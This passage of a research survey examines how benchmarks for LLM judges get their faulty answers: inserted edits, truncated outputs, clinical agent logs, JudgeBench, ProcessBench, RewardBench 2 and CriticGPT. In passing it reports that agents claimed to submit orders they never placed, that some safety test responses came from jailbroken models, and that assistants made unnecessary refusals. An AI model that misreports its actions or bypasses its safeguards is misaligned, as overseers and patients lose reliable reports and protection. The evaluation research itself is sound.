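A model can also give its wrong answers a recognisable style. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this in MedHallu, a benchmark that pairs correct answers drawn from medical abstracts with wrong answers written by a model. About half of the correct answers refer to a particular study's results and make little sense without them, while more than 85% of the wrong answers make sense on their own. A judge could do well on such pairs by choosing whichever answer refers to a study, without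 checking any medical facts. Farrow and colleagues kept only the 490 of 1,000 pairs without this problem.

### The Turkish answers that stopped after five tokens

*The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026) gives the fullest account of problems with model-written errors. Ballı measured the biases of three judges, DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM, in Turkish and English. For each Turkish encyclopedia passage, DeepSeek wrote one answer that was faithful to the passage and one that contradicted it. The English pairs came from HaluEval. The judges had to choose the faithful answer in each pair.

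GLM scored 0.96 in English but only about 0.64 in Turkish. The Turkish score was low in a first sample of 50 items and remained low with 500, where the 95% confidence interval was 0.60 to 0.68. Ballı thought the way GLM splits Turkish words was unlikely to be the cause, since it splits them into fewer pieces than the other two judges do. Technical reports suggested that GLM was trained on relatively little text outside Chinese and English, which seemed a better explanation.

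Ballı then had Gemini write the Turkish answers instead. GLM scored 1.00 on Gemini's items and 0.61 on a set of 200 from DeepSeek. GLM's trouble now seemed to come from DeepSeek's wrong answers in particular rather than from the language, and Ballı treated this as the paper's main finding.

The lengths of the wrong answers were a clue, since DeepSeek's averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. Ballı noticed the difference but treated it as part of the explanation, reasoning that very short answers give a judge little information and would be hardest for the weakest judge.

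Ballı found the real cause by reading the answers. Of DeepSeek's supposedly wrong answers, 81.0% were polite openings, such as "Of course", cut off before any content, 12.2% were exact copies of the correct answer, and 6.8% were other fragments. None was a proper wrong answer. The same code handled DeepSeek's writing and the judging, and it limited every output to five tokens (the word fragments in which models produce text), which is enough for a verdict of "A" or "B" but not for a paragraph. Gemini's answers came from separate code without that limit.

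Ballı raised the output limit to 300 tokens and told the model to leave out polite openings. After that, 98.8% of DeepSeek's wrong answers were valid, their average length was 20 words, and GLM's score rose from 0.61 to 1.00.

The paper calls this score "selection accuracy", but its methods section defines selection as how often a judge makes the same choice when the answer labels change from A and B to 1 and 2. A separate measure, the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer, rose from 0.845 to 0.99 for GLM. The fault lowered that measure too, though by much less.

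Truncation also distorted a real bias by hiding DeepSeek's preference for bullets in longer answers. DeepSeek tended to prefer plain text to a bulleted version when the answer was one or two words long, but chose the bulleted version 81% of the time when the answer had 16 words or more.

A larger sample could not expose the fault, because the verdicts on the broken answers were stable. The swap to Gemini showed that something about DeepSeek's answers mattered, but not what it was. The repaired items, on which GLM scored 1.00, are too easy to reveal much about how judges differ.

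### What a string comparison can check

In software testing, an oracle is a way to decide whether a program's output is correct. Ballı argues that, unlike model-written errors, fixed edits come with an oracle. A script can check a fixed edit by applying the rule to the original again and comparing the result with the stored copy, character by character. An answer that a model wrote freely can't be checked this way. If it has two words, someone has to read it to find out whether the model's full answer was that short or the software cut it off.

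To test the argument, Ballı ran a script meant to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences. The script secretly skipped each sentence with a probability of 30%, leaving 20 unchanged. A string comparison flagged all 20 and passed the other 30, without a person or model reading any of them.

This result was certain in advance because identical strings always match. The control shows that the check is easy to run, but the check only detects whether the text changed, so it would pass the swap of Lyon for Marseille.

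Some mechanical checks also work on model-written errors. A string comparison would have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's answers that were copies, and a word count would have raised suspicion about the rest. Benchmark makers can check more if they have the model edit an existing response and list its changes. Farrow and colleagues did this, then used a script to confirm that the listed changes accounted for every difference between the two versions. Checking therefore depends more on whether the error is an edit to a known text than on whether a script or a model made it.

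Fixed edits can look artificial, and they cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to program. Ballı does not claim that they are more natural. For studies that need fluent, natural-looking errors, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every combination of model, language and instructions before calculating any scores.

The number comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the probability that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is $(1-p)^n$. To see at least one faulty item with probability *C*, a reader needs

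$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

If 30% of items have a fault, reading 13 items is enough for a 99% chance of seeing at least one faulty item (ln 0.01 / ln 0.70 = 12.9). If 10% are faulty, the same chance requires reading 44, and someone who stops at 15 has a 21% chance of seeing no faulty items.

The formula assumes that the reader recognises a faulty item on sight. This is reasonable for a sentence that breaks off after two words, but less so for a subtle factual error. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) had a person insert false information into 88 Korean responses and asked three reviewers to check the altered passages. They discarded 34 responses because the reviewers could not identify the errors. This made the remaining labels more reliable, but probably also removed the errors that judges would have found hardest to detect.

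### Unsafe actions in patient records

Fixed edits work well on structured material, where a patient number or a dose appears in a known place. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) applied them to logs of AI agents looking up results and submitting orders in a simulated hospital record system. The judge reads each log and decides whether it contains an error.

Ghafouri began with 193 correct runs. Each had passed the automatic grader of MedAgentBench, the benchmark that supplied most of the tasks, as well as a stricter rule-based checker. She made 416 copies of these runs and inserted one error into each.

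Ghafouri took several precautions that kept the copies realistic. The wrong patients were other patients in the dataset, and the wrong codes were valid codes for something else. When an edit changed a query, she ran the new query to get the system's actual reply. When an edit changed a dose mentioned in the agent's final answer, she changed the answer to match, which avoids the kind of contradiction in the 500 mg example. She also made 60 harmless edits, such as reordering fields, and these had little effect on the verdicts.

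Clinicians did not review how dangerous the errors were, and 32 of the 34 correct runs with medication orders came from a script rather than an agent. There is some evidence that agents make similar mistakes on their own. Of 1,260 unedited runs, 25% broke at least one of the checker's rules, most often through a missing laboratory check, an incorrect order, or an order that the agent reported but never submitted.

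Ghafouri's main measure is the difference between how often a judge flags the faulty copies and how often it flags the originals:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{faulty copy}) - \Pr(\text{flag}\mid\text{correct original}).$$

A judge that flags everything scores 0. Six judges that saw only the task and the final answer did no better than that. They flagged 56% of the correct runs and about the same share of the faulty ones. In roughly three quarters of the faulty copies the final answer was the same as in the original, so there was nothing for them to detect. When the judges saw the whole run and had instructions to examine each step, Δ rose to 0.75 and they flagged only 6% of the correct runs. They then detected most kinds of error reliably:

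| Inserted error | Faulty copies | Average detection rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | 60 | 99 |
| Another patient's record | 60 | 98 |
| Required laboratory check deleted | 38 | 95 |
| Wrong test, drug or referral code | 60 | 95 |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 93 |
| Order reported but never submitted | 60 | 80 |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 78 |
| Value misreported | 60 | 49 |

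The judges detected 95% of deleted laboratory checks, but Δ was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching correct runs.

Misreported values were the hardest to catch, even though the true value was in the record. Judges detected errors better when they did not see the agent's reasoning. In 9 of 40 "safe" verdicts that Ghafouri reviewed, the judge's explanation acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record. These judges may need clearer instructions about what counts as unsafe rather than a better ability to find errors.

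MedGemma, a version of Google's Gemma trained for medicine, passed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. The other five judges caught all nine.

### Medical errors that rubrics miss

Advice in free text has no fixed fields to edit, so Farrow and colleagues used a model to insert the errors. They wanted to know whether the errors would lower a response's score on HealthBench and two other medical benchmarks that use rubrics. A rubric lists criteria for a particular question. The judge decides which criteria the response meets, and the points add up to a score.

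OpenAI's o3 wrote the original responses. Two models then selected which of 13 error types could apply to each response, since a response that mentions no drug cannot contain a wrong dose. Another model inserted the error. A script checked the edit, and a further model checked that the error was present and could affect a patient's care. If an altered response failed a check, the model that inserted the error had one more attempt.

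To check realism, 12 clinicians and medical students reviewed 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair. In 80.3% of reviews, they said the change could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In one pair, the original advice for a child's ear infection was acetaminophen or ibuprofen, and the altered advice was aspirin. Both reviewers called this harmful, and one cited the risk of Reye's syndrome, a dangerous reaction in children.

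All the reviewers considered wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds important, but they were evenly split on invented evidence, which may leave the advice itself unchanged. They were asked to judge the consequences of an error, not how often models make it. The evidence on frequency is indirect. Farrow and colleagues took their error types from published reports of models' medical failures.

Most of these errors made little difference to the scores. On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie between the original and the altered response. Farrow and colleagues summarise the results as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties, so a rubric that did not distinguish between them would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599, which means the original won only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. Wrong doses and thresholds, on which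 the clinicians had agreed completely, were among the errors the rubrics missed most often.

The rubric is a large part of the problem. Its writers set the criteria before they see the response and cannot anticipate every mistake. If no criterion concerns the dose, a judge that follows the rubric will give the same score whether or not it notices the overdose. The low figure therefore does not measure how often judges would detect errors if they were free to look for them. Ties were still the most common result when Farrow and colleagues repeated part of the test with two other judges.

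A judge that checked each claim against web search results found many of the missed errors, flagging the inserted error in about 78% of 380 pairs with tied scores. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original responses. Nobody had verified that the originals were free of errors, so some of those flags may be correct. The altered version is still the worse of the two, because any error already in the original appears in both, but these pairs can't be used to measure a false alarm rate, which requires responses known to be good.

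### When the error is not the only difference

Showing a judge the original next to the altered copy can make the error much easier to find. Son and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 54 altered Korean responses they had kept. When the judges saw only the altered response, each named the error in 9 cases. When they also saw the original, GPT-4o named it in 26 cases and Claude in 32. The effect does not depend on these models being old, because any judge can compare two nearly identical texts and look at where they differ. Son and colleagues point out that such pairs are rare in practice.

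*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that avoids this shortcut. GPT-5.5 separately writes two conversations about the same document, such as a research paper or a company's annual report, so the conversations differ throughout. In one of them, the assistant makes a single mistake in a single turn. Both conversations give the assistant an opportunity to make that mistake. If the mistake is an invented answer, for example, both users ask about something the document does not cover, and one assistant admits this while the other makes something up. The judge must choose the better conversation, identify the flawed turn, and say which of seven types of flaw it contains.

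Writing everything from scratch makes unintended errors more likely. GPT-5.5, now acting as a checker, rejected 379 of the 1,200 candidate pairs. Tang and colleagues then removed 118 pairs that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong, which left 703. They checked a random 120 of these by hand and found 17 with an incorrect or ambiguous label. They removed those 17 and the 34 hardest remaining pairs, leaving a benchmark of 652.

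If the hand-checked sample was typical, about 83 of the 583 unchecked pairs had the same problems, so removing 34 cannot have eliminated them all. It may still be clear which conversation in an ambiguous pair is better, because only the type of flaw is in doubt. The hand check tested the labels but not the realism of the conversations. To make the conversations realistic, the researchers relied on flaw types from earlier work on assistants' failures and on instructions to keep the flawed turn similar to the others in tone and length.

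RankJudge rates judges and pairs on a single Elo scale, like the one for chess players. A judge with rating $R_j$ gets a pair with rating $R_q$ completely right with probability

$$\Pr(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_q-R_j)/400}}.$$

The hardest flaw was failing to ask for clarification when the user's question was ambiguous, with a median rating of 1525. Disorganised answers came next, at 1475. Invented answers and unnecessary refusals were the easiest, both at 849. Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-ranking judge with a rating of 1505, would therefore get a typical case of missing clarification completely right about 47% of the time and a typical invented answer about 98% of the time. Weaker judges often found the flawed turn but labelled the mistake as evasion, regardless of its actual type.

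Disorganised answers were also hard to produce. The checker rejected 130 of the 174 attempts at one stage, mostly because the answer was still too clear. When the model muddled an answer more severely, it tended to drop or distort a fact, which made the flaw a different one. Only 30 of these pairs reached the final benchmark, so it contains relatively few examples of one of its hardest flaws.

The ranking also depended on which model wrote the conversations. GPT-5.5 was the second-best judge on the conversations it had written. When Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a smaller set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh place and Opus rose from eleventh to third. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order, so writing the conversations seems to give an advantage mainly to the model that wrote them.

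Don-Yehiya and colleagues show how much a judge's success can vary with the same set of inserted errors. Their judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, preferred the original to the altered copy in 96.6% to 99.4% of cases, depending on the type of error. They then had Gemini 3 Flash revise each altered response twice, once with a simulated user comment explaining how to fix the error and once without. The revisions made with the comment repaired the error more often (95.6% against 86.3%), but the judge preferred them less often (27.2% against 37.8%, with the rest ties).

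That preference is not necessarily a mistake, because in most pairs both revisions had repaired the error, and the revision made without feedback may have been better in other ways. The clearer test is the 205 pairs in which only the revision made with feedback had repaired the error. The judge chose that revision in just 54.6% of these pairs and preferred the response that still contained the error in 39.0%.

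The drop from about 98% to 55% has two likely causes. First, the revisions differ in many ways besides the error, and those made without feedback contain more style changes, so the judge may have rewarded polish, as judges did on LLMBar. Second, the 205 errors are harder than average, because Gemini 3 Flash had failed to repair them without help. The experiment does not separate the two effects, but another result suggests that difficulty matters. When Gemini 3 Flash judged revisions by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, it chose the repaired one 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error unaided and 72.2% if it had needed feedback.

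The overall preference also depended on which model revised the responses. When Qwen3-8B revised them, Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred the revisions made with feedback, 51.2% to 34.3%. Where only the revision with feedback had repaired the error, Gemini chose it 80.9% of the time. Many of the errors that Qwen3-8B failed to repair without feedback were probably easy for Gemini, a much stronger model.

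## Failures collected from models' ordinary outputs

Unlike inserted errors, natural failures have to be found. The benchmark maker chooses prompts, samples responses, identifies the incorrect ones, and then pairs them with correct ones or balances the number of correct and incorrect responses.

Even when a benchmark consists entirely of natural failures, they can differ a lot from the failures that users meet, because each step of collection leaves some out. Benchmark makers favour hard prompts because these produce more failures per hour of work, and they collect failures only from the models they sample. Labelling keeps only the mistakes that an expert or a program can recognise, and pairing keeps only the prompts that have both a right and a wrong response.

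### Labelling everything a model wrote

Labelling every response involves the least selection. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a study mainly from the National University of Singapore, used 366 faulty Python programs by high school students. Models wrote comments to help the students fix their programs, and experts labelled all 5,973 comments from six of the models. They found 453 invalid comments, or 7.6%. Of these, 362 gave incorrect advice and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

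Collecting failures from ordinary outputs is slow. Labelling the comments of five of the models took about 200 hours and found 330 invalid ones, or roughly one failure every 36 minutes.

Fourteen models then judged whether each comment was valid or invalid. Most recognised more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had both the highest detection rate (53.5%) and the highest false alarm rate (16.2%).

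Whether Gemini looks better or worse than the others depends on the mix of cases. The accuracies below are calculated from the two error rates, assuming rates of exactly 25% and 4% for the typical judge.

| Judge | Detection rate (%) | False alarm rate (%) | Accuracy if 7.6% are invalid (%) | Accuracy if half are invalid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 0 | 92.4 | 50.0 |
| Typical judge | 25 | 4 | 90.6 | 60.5 |
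| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5 | 16.2 | 81.5 | 68.7 |

Approving every comment is the best of the three strategies when failures occur at their natural rate. Balancing the set would reverse the ranking without changing any comment or verdict. Most judge benchmarks are balanced or paired, so catching failures raises a judge's accuracy much more than it would on the natural mix.

The rarity of failures also limits how far a lenient judge can overstate a model's quality. Even a judge that passed everything would overstate it by only 7.6 points on average, but a judge with many false alarms can understate it by more. In the study's largest error, one judge estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's comments were valid, when the true figure was 92.8%.

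More than a quarter of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so no voting rule could have caught them. A majority vote caught 19.2% of all invalid comments. When Jain and colleagues let any four judges veto a comment, the detection rate rose to 30.9%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments. The study covers a single task, and its newest judges date from 2025, so the 25% detection rate does not apply to natural failures in general.

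### Right and wrong answers from the same model

Failures are much easier to find when a program can check the answers. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* from questions with known answers in existing tests: university-level exam questions from MMLU-Pro, puzzles and mathematics from LiveBench, and contest programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions that it answered both rightly and wrongly, and paired one right answer with one wrong answer to each.

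The answer checkers sometimes rejected a correct answer because of its format, so a judge could have picked the "right" response by its formatting alone. To prevent this, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check each answer again, ignoring format, and dropped the responses on which the two checks disagreed. The finished set has 350 pairs, with 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

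Most questions never produced a pair. Of 1,400 from MMLU-Pro, only 347 had both a right and a wrong answer. If a model answers a question correctly with probability *p*, and its *k* attempts are independent, the chance of getting both kinds of answer is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

With five attempts, the chance of getting both a right and a wrong answer is 94% for a question that the model gets right half the time, but only 23% for one that it gets right 95% or 5% of the time. The method therefore favours questions that the model answers inconsistently, and tends to leave out errors that it makes consistently. GPT-4o's false title for Adam Kalai's dissertation could enter such a benchmark only if another attempt produced the correct title.

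The advantage of this design is that the same model writes both responses. If two models had written them, a judge could go by style or favour the response that resembled its own writing, and a weak model's mistakes might be too obvious. In JudgeBench, the right responses average 562 tokens and the wrong ones 561, so length doesn't help a judge tell them apart. LLMBar's Neighbor pairs, in which a weak model's correct answer is usually paired with a more polished wrong one, have no such control.

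The same design can make the pairs unusually hard for the model that wrote them. A model that answers a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next may also have trouble judging which attempt is correct. To test this, Tan and colleagues made another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. (Later papers that list 620 pairs for JudgeBench count both sets.) Claude's accuracy was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. The second set has a different mix of subjects, but reweighting Claude's scores on GPT-4o's pairs to match that mix lowers its accuracy by only about half a point.

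GPT-4o did not show the same pattern, scoring 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's. Tan and colleagues suggest that Claude, as the stronger reasoner, wrote pairs that were harder for every judge. Still, each model outscored the other on the pairs the other wrote, so the two sets give opposite rankings of these judges.

### JudgeBench scores, old and new

These are some of the original results on GPT-4o's pairs, in per cent. All the judges except the reward model and the plain prompt had instructions to answer the question themselves before comparing the responses.

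| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100.0 | 80.9 |
| o1-preview | 66.2 | 79.6 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 75.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3 | 66.3 | 66.1 | 64.3 | 64.3 |
| Skywork reward model, 27B | 59.7 | 66.3 | 83.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o | 50.7 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
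| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.2 | 48.0 | 66.1 | 61.9 | 50.9 |

The top three are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Their lead over GPT-4o is largest in coding and puzzles and smallest in mathematics and knowledge.

Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's scores as close to random guessing. They showed every pair in both orders to each judge that compares two responses, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the right response at least once and never chose the wrong one. A judge that chose at random each time would score 25%. A 50% baseline is correct for reward models, which score each response separately, so order can't affect their verdicts.

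The rule also distorts comparisons between pairwise judges and reward models. Skywork, a developer of reward models, fine-tuned one of each from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The pairwise judge scored 53.4% and the reward model 62.3%. But the pairwise judge gave contradictory verdicts on 18.9% of the pairs, all of which counted as wrong. If each had counted as half right, as in LLMBar, the judge would have scored 62.9%, about the same as the reward model.

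GPT-4o was about as accurate at judging these pairs (56.6%) as at answering the questions (54.6%). Its accuracy on the questions is partly a result of the selection, which removed questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. It was better at solving the programming tasks than at judging solutions to them (73.8% against 59.5%), but in mathematics it was better at judging (75.0% against 58.9%).

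The newest scores come from smaller or unusual judges and aren't directly comparable with the originals. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) reports 69.1% for Kev-9B, a judge with 9 billion parameters, under the heading "JB", almost certainly JudgeBench. It also reports a flip rate of 38.3%. If a flip is a verdict that changes with the order of the responses, Kev-9B was right in both orders on at most 61.7% of the pairs, so the 69.1% must come from a more lenient rule than requiring the right verdict in both orders. *JudgePanel* (2026) uses all 620 pairs but excludes unreadable verdicts from the calculation. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a judge that relies on embedding similarity scored 47.5%, no better than chance.

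*To Jev or Not to Jev* reports the closest figure for a current frontier model, though from a different test, which used questions from five benchmarks with checkable answers. GPT-5.6 scored 87.7% when it reasoned first and 78.1% when it didn't. The strongest judges of late 2026 would therefore probably beat the 80.9% that o3-mini scored on JudgeBench in early 2025.

Even a perfect score on JudgeBench would cover only part of a judge's work, because the benchmark uses exam questions and contest problems that have an answer key. It leaves out tasks without one, such as writing a letter of complaint or giving advice about a difficult colleague, and so misses every failure that a program can't check, including bad tone, poor judgment and missing context. It also uses questions chosen for their difficulty, which puts its failures on the border between natural and semi-natural.

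### Finding the mistake by hand

An answer key can also miss mistakes in the questions it covers, because a solution can reach the right answer through a wrong step. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens in 3,400 step-by-step solutions that 12 Qwen and Llama models wrote for problems from four mathematics datasets. Half of the solutions in each dataset had the right final answer.

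People with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first wrong step in each solution. The researchers asked only for the first because it is debatable whether steps that follow an error are correct. For example, if a solution finds *x* = 2 when *x* is 3, the next line may be valid algebra applied to the wrong number.

Experts found mistakes in 3.5% of the solutions with correct final answers to GSM8K's grade-school problems, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which has the hardest problems. They counted missing justifications as well as wrong calculations, so some of these solutions may have been incomplete rather than false. The solutions also came from models weaker than today's. Even so, some of the responses labelled correct in JudgeBench's mathematics pairs may also contain errors, and a judge that rejects one for faulty reasoning loses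 a point even if its objection is sound.

Human labelling selects cases differently. Three experts examined each solution, and if they disagreed, up to two more joined them. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues discarded the solution if no three agreed, which happened about 30% of the time. Agreement was harder on faulty solutions. Among the Omni-MATH cases that were kept, the first three experts agreed on 80.1% of the correct solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty ones. The discarded cases probably include many subtle errors that judges would also have found difficult.

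ProcessBench scores a judge by the harmonic mean of two accuracies, *a* on faulty solutions and *b* on correct ones:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

On a faulty solution, the judge must identify the exact step where the solution goes wrong. A judge that accepts every solution gets all the faulty ones wrong, so its score is 0. GPT-4o averaged 61.9 across the four datasets, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, averaged 87.9. The best reward model trained to assess individual steps averaged 56.5.

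Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) introduced ReaLMistake, a benchmark of mistakes outside mathematics, in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*. They wanted errors that experts could label objectively, but ordinary tasks produced too few errors or left too much room for dispute. They therefore designed three tasks in which models were likely to make mistakes. Models had to write a mathematics problem that met several requirements, check every part of a claim against a text, or answer factual questions and recognise any that couldn't be answered, for example because they contained a false detail.

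The researchers designed the tasks to provoke errors, and about 62% of GPT-4's responses and 80% of Llama 2 70B's contained one. That design makes these failures semi-natural. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled 900 responses in about 90 hours. One person labelled each response and another checked the label. The researchers removed 3.8% of the cases as unclear or otherwise unsuitable, a far smaller share than in ProcessBench.

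The strong judges of early 2024 missed most of these errors on two of the tasks. A newer version of GPT-4 caught 59.5% of the errors in the older GPT-4's mathematics problems, but only 11.9% in its checks of claims and 12.6% in its responses to the factual questions. When this judge flagged a response, it was right at least 88% of the time. Llama 2 70B caught 83.2% of the errors in the checks of claims, but did no better than if it had flagged responses at random. Only 62.4% of the responses it flagged contained an error, about the same as the share among all responses (62.9%).

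Listing "error" before "no error" among the possible verdicts in the prompt also raised the detection rate by an average of 16 or 27 percentage points across 12 judges, depending on the wording of the question. Kamoi and colleagues found that the strongest judges were much less sensitive to this order, so a better prompt alone would not have fixed their poor error detection.

The collections differ in more than their subjects:

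| Collection | Cases | Share with an error | Source of the gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | 5,973 comments | 7.6% | Experts label every comment |
| JudgeBench | 350 pairs | One response in each pair | Answer key |
| ReaLMistake | 900 responses | About 72% | One expert labels, another checks |
| ProcessBench | 3,400 solutions | 65% | Agreement of three experts |

Only the first keeps the rate at which models made errors on the task.

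### Where RewardBench 2 gets its bad responses

A benchmark that covers many subjects may have to combine several methods. In RewardBench 2, where a judge picks one good response out of four, Malik and colleagues obtained the bad ones differently in each section:

| Section | Cases | Source of the bad responses | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Models' own errors, plus errors made on request | Two models must agree |
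| Precise instruction following | 160 | Models' own failures | Program |
| Math | 183 | Models' own errors | Majority vote among models' answers, then by hand |
| Safety | 450 | Models' own failures, plus responses from jailbroken models | GPT-4o with a rubric, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to altered prompts | Method only |
| Ties | 102 | Researchers, with help from models | By hand |

Only two sections, with 343 of the 1,865 cases, rely entirely on failures that models produced without being asked to fail. Of these, the instruction-following cases still count as semi-natural in this report, because the researchers added awkward constraints to users' prompts.

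The researchers couldn't get enough natural failures for the Safety section because recent models nearly always refused the requests they were supposed to refuse. So they also sampled weak models and one deliberately made without safeguards. When that wasn't enough, they used system prompts to make other models comply.

The Factuality section combines 213 cases built from models' own errors with 269 built from errors that models were asked to make, which together come to a few more than the final count. The researchers tested each source separately and found that reward models had the most trouble with the natural errors. They kept the requested errors because there weren't enough natural ones to fill the section.

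The first version of *RewardBench* drew largely on existing tests. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists MT-Bench, AlpacaEval, LLMBar's adversarial pairs and pairs of correct and buggy programs among the benchmark's sources. It therefore already mixed natural failures with mismatched and corrupted responses.

Malik and colleagues also wanted new prompts because developers use those older tests to evaluate the models they train with reward models. If reward models are tested on the same prompts, their scores may correlate with the trained models' scores because of the overlap rather than because the reward models are good. About 70% of the new prompts are therefore unpublished requests from real users. Another reason for the redesign was that scores on the first version had become too high to separate the best reward models. Those models score about 20 points lower on the new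 version, partly because the format changed and random guessing now yields 25% instead of 50%.

Another concern was whether the scores predicted how well reward models work in practice. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that, among top reward models, those with higher scores on the first RewardBench tended to give worse results when used to train a language model. RewardBench 2 scores are good predictors of performance on an easier test, in which a reward model picks the best of 16 responses. Across 113 reward models, the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. They predicted the results of training less well, especially when the reward model and the model being trained came from different families.

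The redesign did not change the ranking of judges much in the one direct comparison. Among 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, scores on the two versions of the benchmark correlated at 0.97. The correlation was weaker for other developers' reward models, perhaps because some developers had tuned theirs to the first version.

### When the gold label is wrong

Any method of finding natural failures will mislabel some cases, and wrong labels change a judge's score. Suppose a judge chooses correctly between two responses 90% of the time, and 10% of the gold labels are wrong, independently of the judge's errors. The verdict matches the label when both are right or both are wrong:

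$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82.$$

The judge appears to be 82% accurate, and even a perfect judge would appear to be only 90% accurate. In general, a judge with true accuracy *a*, scored against labels with error rate *e*, has a measured accuracy of

$$A = a(1-e) + (1-a)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a = \frac{A-e}{1-2e}.$$

A researcher who knows *e*, perhaps from carefully relabelling a sample, can use the second formula to recover the true accuracy. If the errors are independent, label noise also keeps the judges in the same order and only shrinks the differences between them, in this case to 80% of their true size.

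None of this holds if the judge and the labeller tend to make the same mistakes. Let *s* be the share of cases on which both are wrong. The measured accuracy is then

$$A = a - e + 2s.$$

For the judge above, independent errors give *s* = 0.01 and a score of 82%. If half of its errors coincide with wrong labels, *s* is 0.05 and the score is 90%. If all of them coincide, the score is 100%. A better judge, with a true accuracy of 95% and independent errors, would score 86% and rank below the first judge in the second and third cases.

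Shared errors are most likely when models supply the labels. In RewardBench 2's Factuality section, GPT-4o labelled the responses, and Malik and colleagues removed about 30% of the cases because Claude 3.7 Sonnet disagreed. This should have made the remaining labels more accurate, but the wrong labels that remain are mistakes both models made, and a judge based on either model could easily repeat them. GPT-5.5 wrote and checked the conversations in RankJudge, and Tang and colleagues ranked it second on that benchmark. Shared labelling errors may have contributed to that result, along with any preference for its own writing.

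Human annotators and AI judges can also make the same errors, for example if both trust a confident tone. Checking against an answer key avoids this problem but, as ProcessBench showed, can miss faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer.

Label noise distorts measured detection rates most when failures are rare. If 1,000 comments had the same share of invalid ones as in Singapore, 76 would be invalid and 924 valid. If the experts mislabeled 2% of each kind, they would correctly mark about 74 comments as invalid and wrongly mark about 18 others. A perfect judge would accept those 18 and so appear to miss a fifth of the failures. Noise of this size could not by itself explain detection rates below 25%, but it could account for some of the "failures" that all 14 judges accepted.

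## Comparisons of inserted and natural errors

A few studies have tested the same models on both inserted and natural errors, which gives a fairer comparison than scores from separate benchmarks. In several of these studies, models that did well on inserted errors did not do well on natural ones, although one recent detector found every natural error in a small test. None of the studies varied only the origin of the errors, so each gap could have other causes.

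### Two sets of bugs for CriticGPT

OpenAI built CriticGPT in 2024 to help people review code written by ChatGPT. It read a question and ChatGPT's answer, then commented on possible errors in the answer. It returned comments rather than a verdict, but it had to find the same errors as a judge would. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on two sets of answers, mostly in Python.

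For the first set, contractors edited ChatGPT's answers to insert subtle bugs. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that a critic model missed it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI did not strictly enforce this last rule. The second set contained answers that an earlier rater had scored low, citing a clear problem. ChatGPT made these bugs itself, so they are natural failures, but the set includes only bugs that a person had already noticed.

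The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average. The difference in difficulty follows from how OpenAI collected the two sets, and it probably affected how CriticGPT compared with human reviewers. Raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time on the detected natural bugs. The lower figure may reflect better human reviews of the natural bugs rather than worse critiques from CriticGPT.

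When McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with ChatGPT as a critic, which one looked more thorough depended on the set of bugs. The full CriticGPT used a search procedure that wrote 28 candidate critiques and picked one by its predicted quality and number of comments, but these results are for a version without the search. On the inserted bugs, this version missed far fewer than ChatGPT did. By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pre-training compute to match it. On the detected bugs, it could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, meaning it left out clear and severe problems more often.

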